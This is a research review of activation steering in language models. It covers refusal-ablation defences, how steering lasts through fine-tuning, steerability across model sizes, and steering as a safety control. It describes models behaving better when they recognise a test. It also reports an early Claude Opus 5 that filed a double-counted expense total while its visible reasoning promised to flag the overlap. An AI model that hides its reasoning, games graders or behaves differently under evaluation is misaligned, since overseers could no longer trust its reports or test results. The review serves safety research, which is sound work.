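ReFAT did much worse in Brugere and colleagues' tests than in those of Yu and colleagues, scoring below the undefended model on five of the eight models. The tests differ in several ways. Brugere and colleagues let the attacker choose the most effective layer, trained each defence with its published default settings and used mostly different models. When they tuned the settings of five defences, most improved, one by 0.32, so the defaults may have understated what some methods can do. Still, ReFAT's original results clearly don't carry over to every model and attack.

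Low harm can also mean that the model has stopped being useful. Latent adversarial training reduced harm to 0.003 in Llama-3.2-1B, but the model then refused 86% of harmless requests. With refusal aliases, only 17% of Gemma-2-2B's answers addressed the question.

INSEP had the best overall score on all eight models when harm was averaged over the five attacks, but Brugere and colleagues designed both the method and the benchmark. The prompts they used to attack the models largely overlapped with INSEP's training data, although they report that the defence also held against an attacker with separate prompts. They didn't test it against attackers who optimise a new direction directly on the defended model, which would be more demanding.

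Most of these defences don't produce steering resistance in the strict sense. If refusal no longer depends on the estimated direction, ablating that direction doesn't remove refusal, so the model has nothing to counteract. The protection is also specific to refusal, so a model trained this way may be as easy as before to steer towards sycophancy or an unrelated topic.

### Steering written into the weights

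Developers can use the same kind of weight edit to build a steered behaviour into a model before release. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such edits survive later fine-tuning. An earlier version, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, appeared at an ICLR 2026 workshop and reached the same main conclusions.

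The edit changes each matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W ← W − a · d(dᵀW)

Here d is a direction of length 1, dᵀW is the part of the matrix that writes along d, and a is the strength. With a = 1, the matrix can no longer write along d. Replacing the minus sign with a plus amplifies what the matrix already writes along d.

Glass and colleagues used this edit to suppress refusals and, separately, to shorten answers in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned all the weights with either supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that a model of human preferences scores highly. The table gives averages over the five models. The share of the effect kept is the average of the five models' shares, so it can't be calculated exactly from the other columns.

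| Behaviour | Original | Steered | After SFT | After RLHF | Effect kept after SFT | Effect kept after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% | 31% | 98% |
| Length when asked to be brief | 108 tokens | 61 tokens | 69 tokens | 59 tokens | 73% | 103% |

SFT thus undid 69% of the refusal ablation on average, though only about 0.1% of its training examples were refusals. The share ranged from 44% in Llama-3-8B to a complete reversal in SOLAR-10.7B. Brevity persisted in all three Llama models but disappeared in SOLAR and mostly disappeared in Qwen3-14B, whose answers were short to begin with.

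Glass and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly the training counteracted each behaviour. The SFT data contained refusals but few examples that favoured long answers. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly by varying the number of refusals. SFT and RLHF also used different data, so the results don't show that RLHF is inherently less likely to undo an intervention. If a model almost never refuses, RLHF also has few refusals to reward, which may be why the ablation lasted.

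SFT reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any of the 20 training runs, and the models' ability to write along the refusal direction recovered by only about 1% on average. Training changed the weights more along the edited direction than along random ones, but the new pattern was almost perpendicular to the one the edit had removed. The models must therefore have regained refusal in some way other than by reversing the edit.

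The models may have learned to refuse afresh from the new examples. Glass and colleagues argue against this because SFT barely changed refusal rates in unsteered models, but four of the five already refused at least 96% of harmful requests, so their rates could hardly rise. The fifth, SOLAR, went from 60% to 79%. Fine-tuning an ablated model on refusals also resembles ReFAT, a method from Yu and colleagues that deliberately trains a model to refuse while the usual refusal direction is missing.

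A developer therefore can't confirm that a steered behaviour has survived by checking the weights, and has to test the behaviour again after each round of training. Steering the model again may not help. Glass and colleagues suspect that the old direction no longer controls the recovered refusals, but they didn't test this. Ablating the old direction and a newly estimated one in separate runs would show whether refusal had moved to a new direction or become harder to remove altogether.

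## Do larger and more capable models resist steering more?

Larger models responded less to steering in some published studies and more in others, but several of these studies used steering strengths that aren't comparable between models. The most careful comparison found no clear trend among models with up to 14 billion parameters. Recovery partway through an answer is a separate behavior, and so far only one large model has shown it often.

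### Evidence that larger models are harder to steer

In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested CAA on Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. All their questions tested refusal. One, for example, asked for help stealing money and offered a refusing answer and a complying one. They added or subtracted a refusal vector at one layer at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the refusing answer changed.

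They summarise the largest effect, y, in a model with x billion parameters as

y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

The formula gives effects of about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model, so nearly all of the drop is between the 7B and 13B models. The formula has three adjustable numbers and the study had only three models, so it would fit almost any three effects that fall and then level off. It also implies that the effect never drops below 0.081, however large the model.

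Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after the injection, but the results don't fit this explanation well. Steering worked best about 40% of the way through each model, which leaves roughly 19 later layers in the 7B model, 24 in the 13B model and 48 in the 70B model. Steering's effect fell by about 12 percentage points from the 7B to the 13B model, which has five more of these later layers, but by only one point from the 13B to the 70B model, which has 24 more.

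*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters across 16 combinations of dataset and steering method, using a combined score for success, coherence and diversity of the steered text. The smaller model scored significantly higher in eight combinations, the larger one did in two, and the other six were inconclusive. The larger model's average was also lower when success was scored alone, so coherence alone doesn't explain the difference.

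The post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* suggests how resistance could grow with capability. Steering works only within a window of strengths, too strong for the model to recover from but too weak to break it. If better models recover from stronger steering but break at the same strength, the window eventually closes. In the post's first test, the larger Gemma 3 models became incoherent before they called a caracara an owl. In a follow-up with two more factual questions on the three smallest models, the window was again narrower in the larger ones.

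For all of these questions, the steering pushed the model towards a false statement about a well-known fact, which is probably unusually hard. The author agrees, but worries more about the difference between model sizes than about the overall difficulty. A commenter who steers by changing the weights instead of the activations reported no clear limit in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

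The remaining evidence, the gap in ESR rates between Llama-3.3-70B and the four smaller models, only weakly supports a size trend. The gap depends on a single large model, and in Gemma 2, the only family tested at three sizes, the rate stayed under 1% from 2 to 27 billion parameters.

### Evidence that larger models are easier to steer

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), published in *Science* in February 2026, reports the opposite trend. Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and their co-authors steered Llama models towards 512 concepts, including fears, moods and fields of expertise, and found that "newer, larger models are more steerable". This finding doesn't separate the effect of size from that of newer training.

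*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026), a follow-up by one of the same researchers, shows how much such results depend on the method. It used the same 512 concepts and made each vector by contrasting prompts that began with an instruction, such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage", with prompts that didn't. This approach requires choosing a token at which to read the activations, usually one of the last before the answer. Those tokens only mark whose turn it is to speak.

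In Llama 3.1 8B, the token used in the *Science* paper gave working vectors for 49.3% of the concepts. When Davarmanesh and colleagues picked the token with the most attention to the added instruction at each layer, the share rose to 78.2%. Their full method reached about 95%. For fears alone, reading a different marker raised the success rate from about 10% to 75%.

Hundreds of concepts that seemed to resist steering in this model therefore only needed a better vector. A fixed recipe for building vectors might likewise read the right token in one model and the wrong token in another, which would look like a difference in steerability. If an 8B model already reaches 95%, a larger one can improve by at most five points on this test.

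*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* studied Pythia models ranging from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It used linear accessibility to predict that 5 of 23 concepts would be steerable in the smallest model and 9 of 23 in the largest, though the number stopped growing at 2.8 billion parameters. The measured effect of steering was also greater in the largest model, but it was small in both. Steering raised the target token's probability by an average of 0.011 in the smallest model and 0.037 in the largest.

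Part of this growth may come from larger models knowing more. In Gemma-2-2B, accessibility was 0.47 or higher on prompts the model answered correctly, apart from rounding, and no more than 0.17 on those it got wrong. If a very small model doesn't know a country's capital, a vector has little to bring out. Steerability could therefore rise with size among small models and still fall among large ones, where a lack of basic knowledge no longer limits it.

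### Equal strengths can be unequal pushes

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) shows that the same raw strength can change activations by different relative amounts in different models, a problem that affects many of these comparisons. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the same raw strength added a vector 12% to 27% as long as the activation, and this percentage didn't rise or fall steadily with model size.

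Suppose that model A has activations of length 50 and a steering vector of length 6, while model B has activations of length 200 and a steering vector of length 54. Suppose also that both models' behaviour changes once the added vector exceeds 20% of the activation's length, and that their text breaks down above 50%.

| Raw strength | Push in model A | Result in A | Push in model B | Result in B |
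|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | No change | 27% | Steered |
| 2 | 24% | Steered | 54% | Text breaks down |

The two models are equally sensitive, but a researcher would conclude that B is easier to steer at strength 1 and the opposite at strength 2.

The differences can be much larger than in this example. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tested 150 concepts on three models with between 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. With vectors taken from a probe, Llama 3.2 3B needed less than a twentieth of the strength that the other two needed. Models of similar size can therefore need very different raw strengths, even with the same method.

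Wu and colleagues first ran an uncorrected test on the Qwen3 models. They used raw strengths, a fixed layer two-thirds of the way through the model, and the probability of a single target token as the measure. The effect of steering rose steadily with size, like an ability that emerges in larger models. To correct this, they replaced the raw vector with

h ← h + c · ‖h‖ · d

where d is the steering direction scaled to length 1, ‖h‖ is the length of the activation and c is the share to add. At c = 0.2, every model receives a push equal to 20% of its activation's length.

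They also chose the layer and the value of c separately for each model, using some concepts to choose and others to test. The new measure was how much steering raised the log-probability of words for the target concept, such as Paris, relative to words for a control concept, such as Tokyo. The average effects, from the smallest model to the largest, were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1. The fitted slope was +0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73.

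That slope is small. Going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters takes about 4.5 doublings, so the total increase is 1.4, compared with an average effect of 12. At the top of the interval, the increase would be 3.3, or a little over a quarter of the average.

The true uncertainty is probably greater than this interval, which reflects variation between concepts but not between training runs. The effects in neighbouring models jump from 9.4 to 17.2, then drop to 6.9. Wu and colleagues found the same slope in a second analysis with the same corrections, but the interval was eight times as wide (−2.87 to +4.05). They attribute this to using three test prompts per concept instead of six. Halving the number of prompts should widen an interval by about 40% at most, so it doesn't fully explain the difference.

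Wu and colleagues report that the false trend appeared only with raw strengths, the single-token measure and the fixed layer together. With the better measure, raw strengths at the fixed layer gave a slope of +0.22, with an interval that just included zero. Correcting the strength and layer as well did not make the slope any flatter. The study shows that uncorrected choices can produce a convincing rise, but it does not show that size has no effect.

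### A possible decline above 14 billion parameters

Wu and colleagues also tested five models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and steering had a clear effect in all of them. For four of the five, the study also included a smaller model from the same family, which allows a rough comparison.

| Family | Smaller model | Effect | Larger model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 11.0 | 70B | 4.5 |
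| Qwen3 | 14B | 13.1 | 32B | 4.9 |
| Mistral | 8B | 7.0 | 24B | 5.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 21.0 | 27B | 22.9 |

The effect is smaller in the larger model in three of the four families, and less than half as large in two of those. Wu and colleagues rightly don't conclude that the effect shrinks with model size. To save computing time, they tested fewer layers and strengths on the large models, so they may have missed the best setting. They did test the layer 80% of the way through the model, which worked best in every smaller Qwen3 model, so a missed strength is a more likely explanation than a missed layer. Running the full search on the large models would show whether the decline is real.

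### How the criticism applies to each study

This problem could affect Ali and colleagues' result. They tried every layer but didn't vary the strength, and they set each vector's length from the average difference between paired activations rather than from the length of the residual stream. The 70B model may therefore have received a weaker or stronger push than the 7B model. Wu and colleagues point out that uncorrected strengths can produce a false decline as easily as a false rise. Comparing the lengths of the vectors and activations in the three Llama 2 models would be enough to check which applies here.

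The measured effects in the Pythia models have the same weakness because they also come from raw differences in activations, but the count of steerable concepts avoids it because it involves no steering.

This problem also affects the *Science* paper's method if it applies one coefficient to every model. Davarmanesh and colleagues describe the typical coefficient as a number between −1 and 1 that multiplies a concept vector, without reference to the activation's length. Tuning the coefficient separately for each model would mostly solve this by comparing each model at its best setting, but it wouldn't fix the problem of reading the wrong token.

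Tests that raise the steering strength until the text breaks down avoid most of the problem. The Gemma 3 test measures whether the model changes its answer before it becomes incoherent, which doesn't depend on the units of strength. The test is therefore more informative about size than its informality suggests, though it used a very simple vector. The OLMo comparison also varied the strength, so it depends less on any single value.

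The raw-strength criticism doesn't apply to the ESR comparison, because McKenzie and colleagues calibrated the steering strength for each latent by its effect. But this calibration also removes any difference in how hard the models are to push off topic. If Llama-3.3-70B damped the vectors strongly, the search would have settled on higher strengths. The ESR rates therefore compare only how the models respond after steering has taken effect.

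The calibrated strengths could show the other kind of resistance. If the threshold were 15% of the activation's length in an 8B model and 30% in a 70B model, the larger model would need twice the relative push to reach the same score. But the difference might arise because the 8B model's vector is better aimed, so the comparison would need vectors of similar quality in both models.

### Size or training?

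The larger models in these studies usually differ from the smaller ones in more than size. McKenzie and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of scale, architecture and training. Their two Llama models, for example, come from different releases, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3.

Open models would allow a cleaner comparison. Running the ESR experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B would show how resistance changes with size within the 3.1 release, and with training between the two 70B models. The vectors that McKenzie and colleagues made from Wikipedia titles would work well here because they don't require an SAE for each model.

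The Qwen3 results can't replace such a test. Those models are base versions, trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Wu and colleagues also measured only the probabilities of a few words, which don't show whether a steered model would restart its answer and return to the question after two paragraphs.

Training could matter more than size for restarts. Fine-tuning on written corrections made Llama-3.1-8B restart more often without making it larger. If later Llama training included more conversations where an assistant admits a mistake, that alone might explain why Llama-3.3-70B apologises.

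### Models trained to reason and backtrack

Models trained to reason at length often reconsider their work in writing, using phrases like those the ESR judge counts, so we might expect them to restart more often under steering. McKenzie and colleagues didn't test any such models.

Testing a reasoning model would require a different measure, because reasoning models also restart in normal use. Llama-3.3-70B never restarted without steering, so every restart in the main experiment could be attributed to the steering or the text it produced. For a reasoning model, researchers would have to subtract the normal restart rate and count only restarts that follow off-topic text. They would also have to score the reasoning and the final answer separately, because the model might go off topic and recover before answering.

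Steering experiments on reasoning models have mostly addressed other questions. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) steered gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open reasoning model, towards considering other interpretations of a question. Its method had a substantial effect in 23 of 33 cases, compared with 10 for a single SAE latent and 16 for a combination of five. So at least some vectors work well in this model, even though Cox and colleagues found that their vectors changed the model's answers little more than random ones did. The two results are compatible because the model hedges readily, while a vector for "yes" or "no" has to compete with the reasoning the model writes out.

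These results don't show whether the model would recover from an irrelevant topic. Backtracking may also be an unreliable defence, because it can itself be steered. The vector in the *VERS* experiment almost eliminated expressions of doubt from a reasoning model's working. An attacker, or a developer who wanted steering to last, could add such a vector alongside the main one.

Even when a model can backtrack, steering also may not improve its reasoning. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 3 million parameters to play a game in which it combines up to six numbers to reach a target. The model can write a marker to abandon a dead end and return to an earlier position. Because the game has exact rules, they could check at every step whether the target was still reachable.

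Linear probes predicted whether the model's final answer would be correct, and their predictions improved as the solution went on. Near the end, they ranked a randomly chosen successful attempt above a failed one about 94% of the time. But none of the directions that Nwadike and colleagues tried consistently improved the answers, not even the vectors they had trained directly to make correct answers more likely. As in Liu's test on medical questions, the signal probably reflects how the solution is going without controlling it. The model is too small to provide much evidence about large reasoning models, but the result shows that when steering fails in a model that has learned to backtrack, the cause need not be resistance.

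### Which models researchers have steered

Most published comparisons of steering across model sizes use open models from a few families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, Mistral, Phi and Pythia, with up to about 72 billion parameters. Researchers have also steered small and medium-sized reasoning models and a few diffusion language models, though not to compare sizes.

Closed models are harder to study because steering requires access to a model's activations. According to UC San Diego, the method in the *Science* paper could not be tested on closed models such as Claude. Anthropic has steered several Claude models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1, but its published tests of concept vectors and introspection didn't measure how often a model recovers during an answer.

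Llama-3.3-70B is the only model known to recover openly from steering more than rarely, and *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* notes that it was not a frontier model even when it was released. Current models are far more capable, and many have had extensive reasoning training, so their ESR rates could be much higher or close to zero. Their developers already have the access needed to measure those rates.

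## How far can steering be relied on as a safety control?

Steering can change safety-relevant behaviour by a useful amount, but the published evidence doesn't support using it as the only safeguard. Researchers have mainly tried using it to suppress evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) during safety tests, and to keep a model near its normal assistant character, which could make deployed models safer. If a model resists steering, it could appear safer in a test than it is, or a deployed safeguard could fail.

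### Suppressing evaluation awareness

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results will overstate how safe it is in use. In 2025, Tim Hua and colleagues tried to remove this recognition by steering a model trained to act differently under evaluation. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the steered model behaved more as it would in deployment, even when the prompt contained a sign that it was being tested.

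Anthropic used the same approach in its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6. It found that inhibiting evaluation awareness led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects elsewhere. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results in *Claude Opus 4.6* from the model's system card, the safety report published with its release.

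Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may cooperate with misuse more often in real use than the tests suggest, or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be equally suspicious in real use. Because models can resist steering, a third possibility is that the steering removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested.

Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 20% when it doesn't, and that it recognises 80% of tests. Without steering, it would comply with 5.6% of harmful requests during testing. If steering removed all awareness of being tested, the rate would rise to 20%. But if the model resisted the steering and still recognised 60% of tests, the rate would rise only to 9.2%, and the developer would underestimate the true rate by more than half.

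A developer can't rule out that a steered model still recognizes a test by counting how often it mentions one. According to Mowshowitz, steering Opus 4.6 reduced the awareness it voiced but, on at least some measures, had little effect on the awareness it didn't voice. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also reports almost no voiced awareness in most of the open-weight models it tested on scenarios designed to tempt them into misbehaving, which leaves little to count.

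Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes a case that such a count would miss. An early version of the model was auditing expenses and noticed that it was about to count one receipt twice. In its visible reasoning, it wrote that it would note the overlap. At the same point, a tool that translates activations into short descriptions produced the phrase "the grader likely won't care", although nothing in the task mentioned a grader. The model's final report included the double-counted total and didn't mention the overlap.

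### How resistance could affect such a test

Damping would leave the model more aware of the test than researchers would expect from the size of the steering vector. This might be a particular problem here because the clues that it is a test usually remain in the prompt. Later layers could use them to recompute whether the model is being tested, much as diffusion language models seem to recompute how much of their text they have filled in. Compensation would matter more if researchers suppressed the awareness by ablation.

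Awareness of being tested could also return through the model's own text. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, took unsteered answers from Qwen3-32B in which the model's reasoning mentioned a test, cut each answer off just before the sentence with the mention, and let the model continue. In 66% of the continuations, the model again wrote that it was being tested, often in the next sentence. The researchers removed only text, so this isn't steering resistance. But it suggests that the prompt and the earlier reasoning can bring the idea back, so a vector applied to only part of an answer might have little lasting effect.

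Steering meant to make a model less aware of being evaluated could have the opposite effect if the model detects the injection. The model might take it as a sign of an experiment and become more careful. Models rarely report injections unless a prompt asks about them, and nobody appears to have tested whether injections make them suspect an evaluation. A developer could test this by steering the model with unrelated vectors of the same relative size and measuring whether evaluation awareness rises.

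### When steering changes more than awareness

Even when steering against evaluation awareness changes a test result, reduced awareness may not be the reason. Feng and colleagues compared two ways to suppress this awareness in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. One was a steering vector modelled on the work of Hua and colleagues. The other replaced the activations of selected neurons with their averages from passages that didn't mention a test.

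On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, the steering vector reduced refusals but only slightly reduced how often the model mentioned being tested. The vector may have acted on refusal directly, since a direction for evaluation awareness can overlap with one for refusal. A developer who looked only at refusals might conclude that the vector had removed the model's awareness of being tested and exposed its real behaviour.

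The neuron method was much better at suppressing mentions of a test. Without it, 12.6% to 51.8% of answers mentioned one, depending on the model and benchmark. Replacing 5,000 neurons reduced this to at most 1.4%. But the method also reduced refusals on questions whose original answers hadn't mentioned a test. On one set of these questions, Feng and colleagues found that replacing 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, while replacing 30,000 random neurons lowered it to 54.5%.

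They then repeated the intervention while preserving the neurons' direct effect on the refusal direction. This allowed them to divide the fall in refusals into three parts:

| Possible cause of the fall in refusals | Share of the fall |
|---|---|
| The reasoning no longer mentions a test | 4–10% |
| Unvoiced awareness, or other internal changes | 39–47% |
| Direct effect on the refusal direction | 48–57% |

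About half of the fall therefore did not depend on whether the model believed it was being tested. The first two shares are upper limits on the effects of voiced and unvoiced awareness of being tested. These figures come from one model and one benchmark, and refusal may depend on more than the one direction that Feng and colleagues preserved.

Steering can also change what kind of test a model still suspects. Zhuang and Aranguri applied a vector from Hua and colleagues to Qwen3-32B on 55 harmful requests, and sorted the answers that mentioned a test by what the model thought the test was for. Without steering, the model refused 79.8% of the time when it suspected a test of its safety, 77.2% when it mentioned a test but gave no purpose, and 42.6% when it suspected a test of its abilities. When it mentioned no test, it refused 34.7% of the time.

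Steering away from awareness changed this mix. Among answers that mentioned a test, the share with suspicions about abilities fell from 28.9% to 18.7%, while the share with unspecified suspicions rose from 18.5% to 41.9%. The two types linked to frequent refusal together made up 80% of the remaining suspicions, up from about 62%. The comparison is rough because the steered model never mentioned a test on some requests, so the two mixes come from partly different requests.

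Steering vectors for different concepts can have similar effects. Zhuang and Aranguri cite a replication in a large open-weight model, in which unrelated control vectors could match the effects of vectors made to suppress evaluation awareness. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that in GPT-OSS-20b, SAE latents for sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as latents for scheming did. A change in behaviour under steering is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with the effects of control vectors.

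A null result from steering can be just as ambiguous. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), steering to suppress evaluation awareness barely changed the self-preservation score of Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B. The paper takes this as a sign that awareness wasn't distorting its measurements. But the unsteered model used words related to testing at a rate of only 0.8%, so there may have been little to suppress. Steering the other way raised that rate to 5.2% and lowered the self-preservation score from 56.7% to 39.9%, which shows that the direction could influence behaviour but not whether the suppression worked.

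Prompts sometimes work better than steering vectors. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model whose output includes a marker that responds strongly to signs of an evaluation. A line in the system prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero on every dataset, and no steering vector worked as well. However, a model trained to show a marker may follow such a line more readily than a capable model that has reason to doubt it.

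### Holding a model near its assistant persona

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used steering to keep models from slipping into harmful characters. They asked each model to play up to 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a bard. They then computed a direction, the Assistant Axis, by taking the model's average activation when it answered as itself and subtracting its average activation in the roles it fully adopted. Models tended to move down this axis during emotional conversations and philosophical ones about AI, and they gave harmful answers more often when they were low on it.

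Their intervention, activation capping, sets a minimum for this position:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, h · v is the activation's position along it, and τ is the minimum allowed position. Suppose τ is 5. If the position is 3, the bracket equals −2, so the formula adds 2 units along v and brings the position up to 5. If the position is 7, the bracket equals 0 and the activation doesn't change. Ordinary steering would add the same amount in both cases.

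Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions they had recorded, which was roughly the normal assistant's position. They capped activations in layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B and layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen3-32B, at every token. On 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful request with an instruction to play a suitable character, harmful responses fell by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence did not fall overall.

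That is a large effect for a method that needs no retraining, but it leaves many failures. The unsteered models gave harmful responses to these prompts 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, so a 60% cut would leave a rate of about 26% to 35%. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the minimum partly by how much they reduced harm on this kind of prompt, so the effect may be somewhat smaller on new attacks.

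Llama-3.3-70B is also the model that openly recovers from steering, but the two experiments differ. McKenzie and colleagues pushed it off topic at a single layer, about 40% of the way through the model, and didn't test interventions at several layers. Capping acts at much later layers and pushes the model towards its usual behaviour, so the capped text should rarely look as out of place as the instructions about body positions did.

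A restart could still undo the protection. If the prompt asks for a violent extremist and the capped model begins with advice about peaceful boycotts, its answer doesn't match the requested character, so it might apologise and return to the role. Lu and colleagues judged the responses for harm rather than counting restarts, so their 60% figure should already reflect any such recovery. That figure doesn't show what would happen in much longer answers.

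Capping partly protects against damping. If a layer within the capped range pushes the position below the minimum, the next cap raises it again. Lu and colleagues found that they had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. This could be because later layers undo part of a single cap, or because a single cap is too small a change. In Llama-3.3-70B, fewer than ten layers follow the last cap, which leaves little room for further damping.

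But the cap controls only the position along one direction. If other directions also encode a harmful character, the model can express it while staying above the minimum. This failure comes from the vector's limits and can happen even if the model does not resist steering.

Language is a more practical limit on steering. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted Qwen3-32B's assistant axis separately in 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. In all 30 other languages, the assistant's normal activations fell below the minimum calibrated on English.

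An English cap would therefore alter ordinary answers in those languages, and would intervene most strongly in those with the least text online. Yoo and colleagues measured these positions but didn't test how capping changed the answers. Their steering experiments suggest that the practical difference may be smaller than the positions imply. Across nine languages, steering towards the assistant reduced the rate of clear help with harmful requests from 51.1% to as little as 22.9%, and at high strengths the English axis worked about as well as each language's own.

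### Could resistance protect a model?

Someone who can alter a model's activations, perhaps because they have downloaded its weights or broken into a server, could steer it towards harmful behaviour. A process that weakens steering would make this harder. McKenzie and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest that instructions to stay on topic could be an easy defence to add.

At the measured rates, steering resistance would be weak protection against an attacker. Llama-3.3-70B openly recovered in 3.8% of steered answers, or 14.8% with the best instruction tested. The latents in those tests were chosen at random, whereas an attacker could look for vectors that rarely cause a restart, or repeat a request after a failed attempt. Anyone who has the weights can also edit them.

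Resistance may also weaken protective vectors as much as hostile ones, or even more. If a hostile vector produces a harmful answer that is fluent and relevant, the text may contain nothing that would lead the model to correct itself. An unexpected refusal caused by a protective vector could look more out of place. It is unknown whether either happens in practice.

The same direction can be used to reduce or increase harmful compliance. When Yoo and colleagues reversed the assistant axis, clear help with harmful requests rose from 51.1% to 57.7%. This increase was much smaller than the decrease from steering the other way, but the difference isn't good evidence of resistance, because the reversed steering was weaker and the prompts already told the model to play a harmful character, which left less for the vector to add.

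### How worried should developers be?

Open recovery is too rare to distort most safety tests much. In the earlier example, completely removing evaluation awareness raised compliance with harmful requests to 20%. If the model regained that awareness in 3.8% of answers, the measured rate would still be 19.3%. Incomplete removal at the start could cause a far larger error, reducing the measured rate to 9.2%.

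A 3.8% rate would matter more in deployment, where a safeguard with that failure rate would fail in 38,000 of every million answers that needed it. But the 3.8% comes from steering towards concrete, irrelevant topics, and the rate for a safety vector or a cap could be quite different.

McKenzie and colleagues say the most important cases still to test are steering towards harmful content, evaluation awareness and honesty. The newer studies of evaluation awareness and the assistant persona measure how well steering works in some of these cases, but none appears to measure how often a model openly recovers. Researchers could add this measurement fairly easily by marking each restart in their existing steered answers and comparing the target behaviour before and after it.

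### What a developer would have to show

Before relying on steering, a developer should measure its effect on outputs as long as those the model will produce in use. A score for the first paragraph doesn't measure how well steering holds up in an agent that works for hours. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depended mainly on the latest user message, which predicted 53% to 77% of the variation. A correction made early in a conversation may therefore no longer matter a few messages later. The researchers illustrated capping in several longer conversations, but individual cases can't establish how often it fails.

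Steering strength also needs to be stated relative to the length of the activations at each steered layer. Zhuang and Aranguri give a multiplier of 0.6 at four layers. Lu and colleagues scaled their ordinary steering vectors to the average length of the residual stream, and Yoo and colleagues did this separately for each language. For capping, the useful figures are how often the cap acts and how far it moves the activation when it does. If the cap acts on nearly every token in Swahili but few in English, users of the two languages are receiving different interventions.

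Steering results from one model can't be assumed to hold for another. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering a model's awareness of being tested changes its compliance with harmful requests, and the study's abstract, published as *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, reports that the effect differs between models. Whether resistance to steering grows with model size is unresolved, so developers can't simply correct for size. Fine-tuning can also restore a behaviour that steering had removed, so developers need to test again after each update as well as each release.

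A developer also needs to check that the steering changed the state it was meant to change. The capping formula guarantees that the position at the capped layer doesn't fall below the minimum, so a check on capping should use a different measure, preferably one taken near the end of the model and built from different data.

Feng and colleagues trained a probe for evaluation awareness on a separate dataset and applied it near the end of QwQ-32B. Before the model had written anything, replacing 30,000 of the selected neurons lowered the probe's reading by 1.98 units, while replacing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 1.07. More than half of the fall might therefore come from disturbing so many neurons, whatever they represent. The probe also ranked a test passage above a deployment passage only about 81% of the time. Such a check is still much better than counting mentions of a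 test, especially alongside the controls that distinguish resistance from an ineffective vector.

The last requirement is a second safeguard that doesn't fail for the same reasons as steering. For safety tests, the obvious choice is to make the test more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly and colleagues (2026) built a testing tool for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that simulates real deployment, and none of the models they tested could reliably tell its output from real deployment data. Realism makes a model less aware that it is being tested without changing its activations directly, so there is no injected vector for the model to dampen or detect.

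Making tests more realistic also has limits. When UK AISI tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the model mentioned a possible test in only 9.8% of one set of runs and 2.8% of another. The institute attributes these low rates mainly to its realism methods. But when Opus 5 was asked to pick out the real deployment data from pairs for the first set, it was right 95% of the time. This was higher than in earlier results, partly because the prompts for the comparison task were better. UK AISI concludes that it can't be confident the model's good behaviour in these tests represents its behaviour in deployment.

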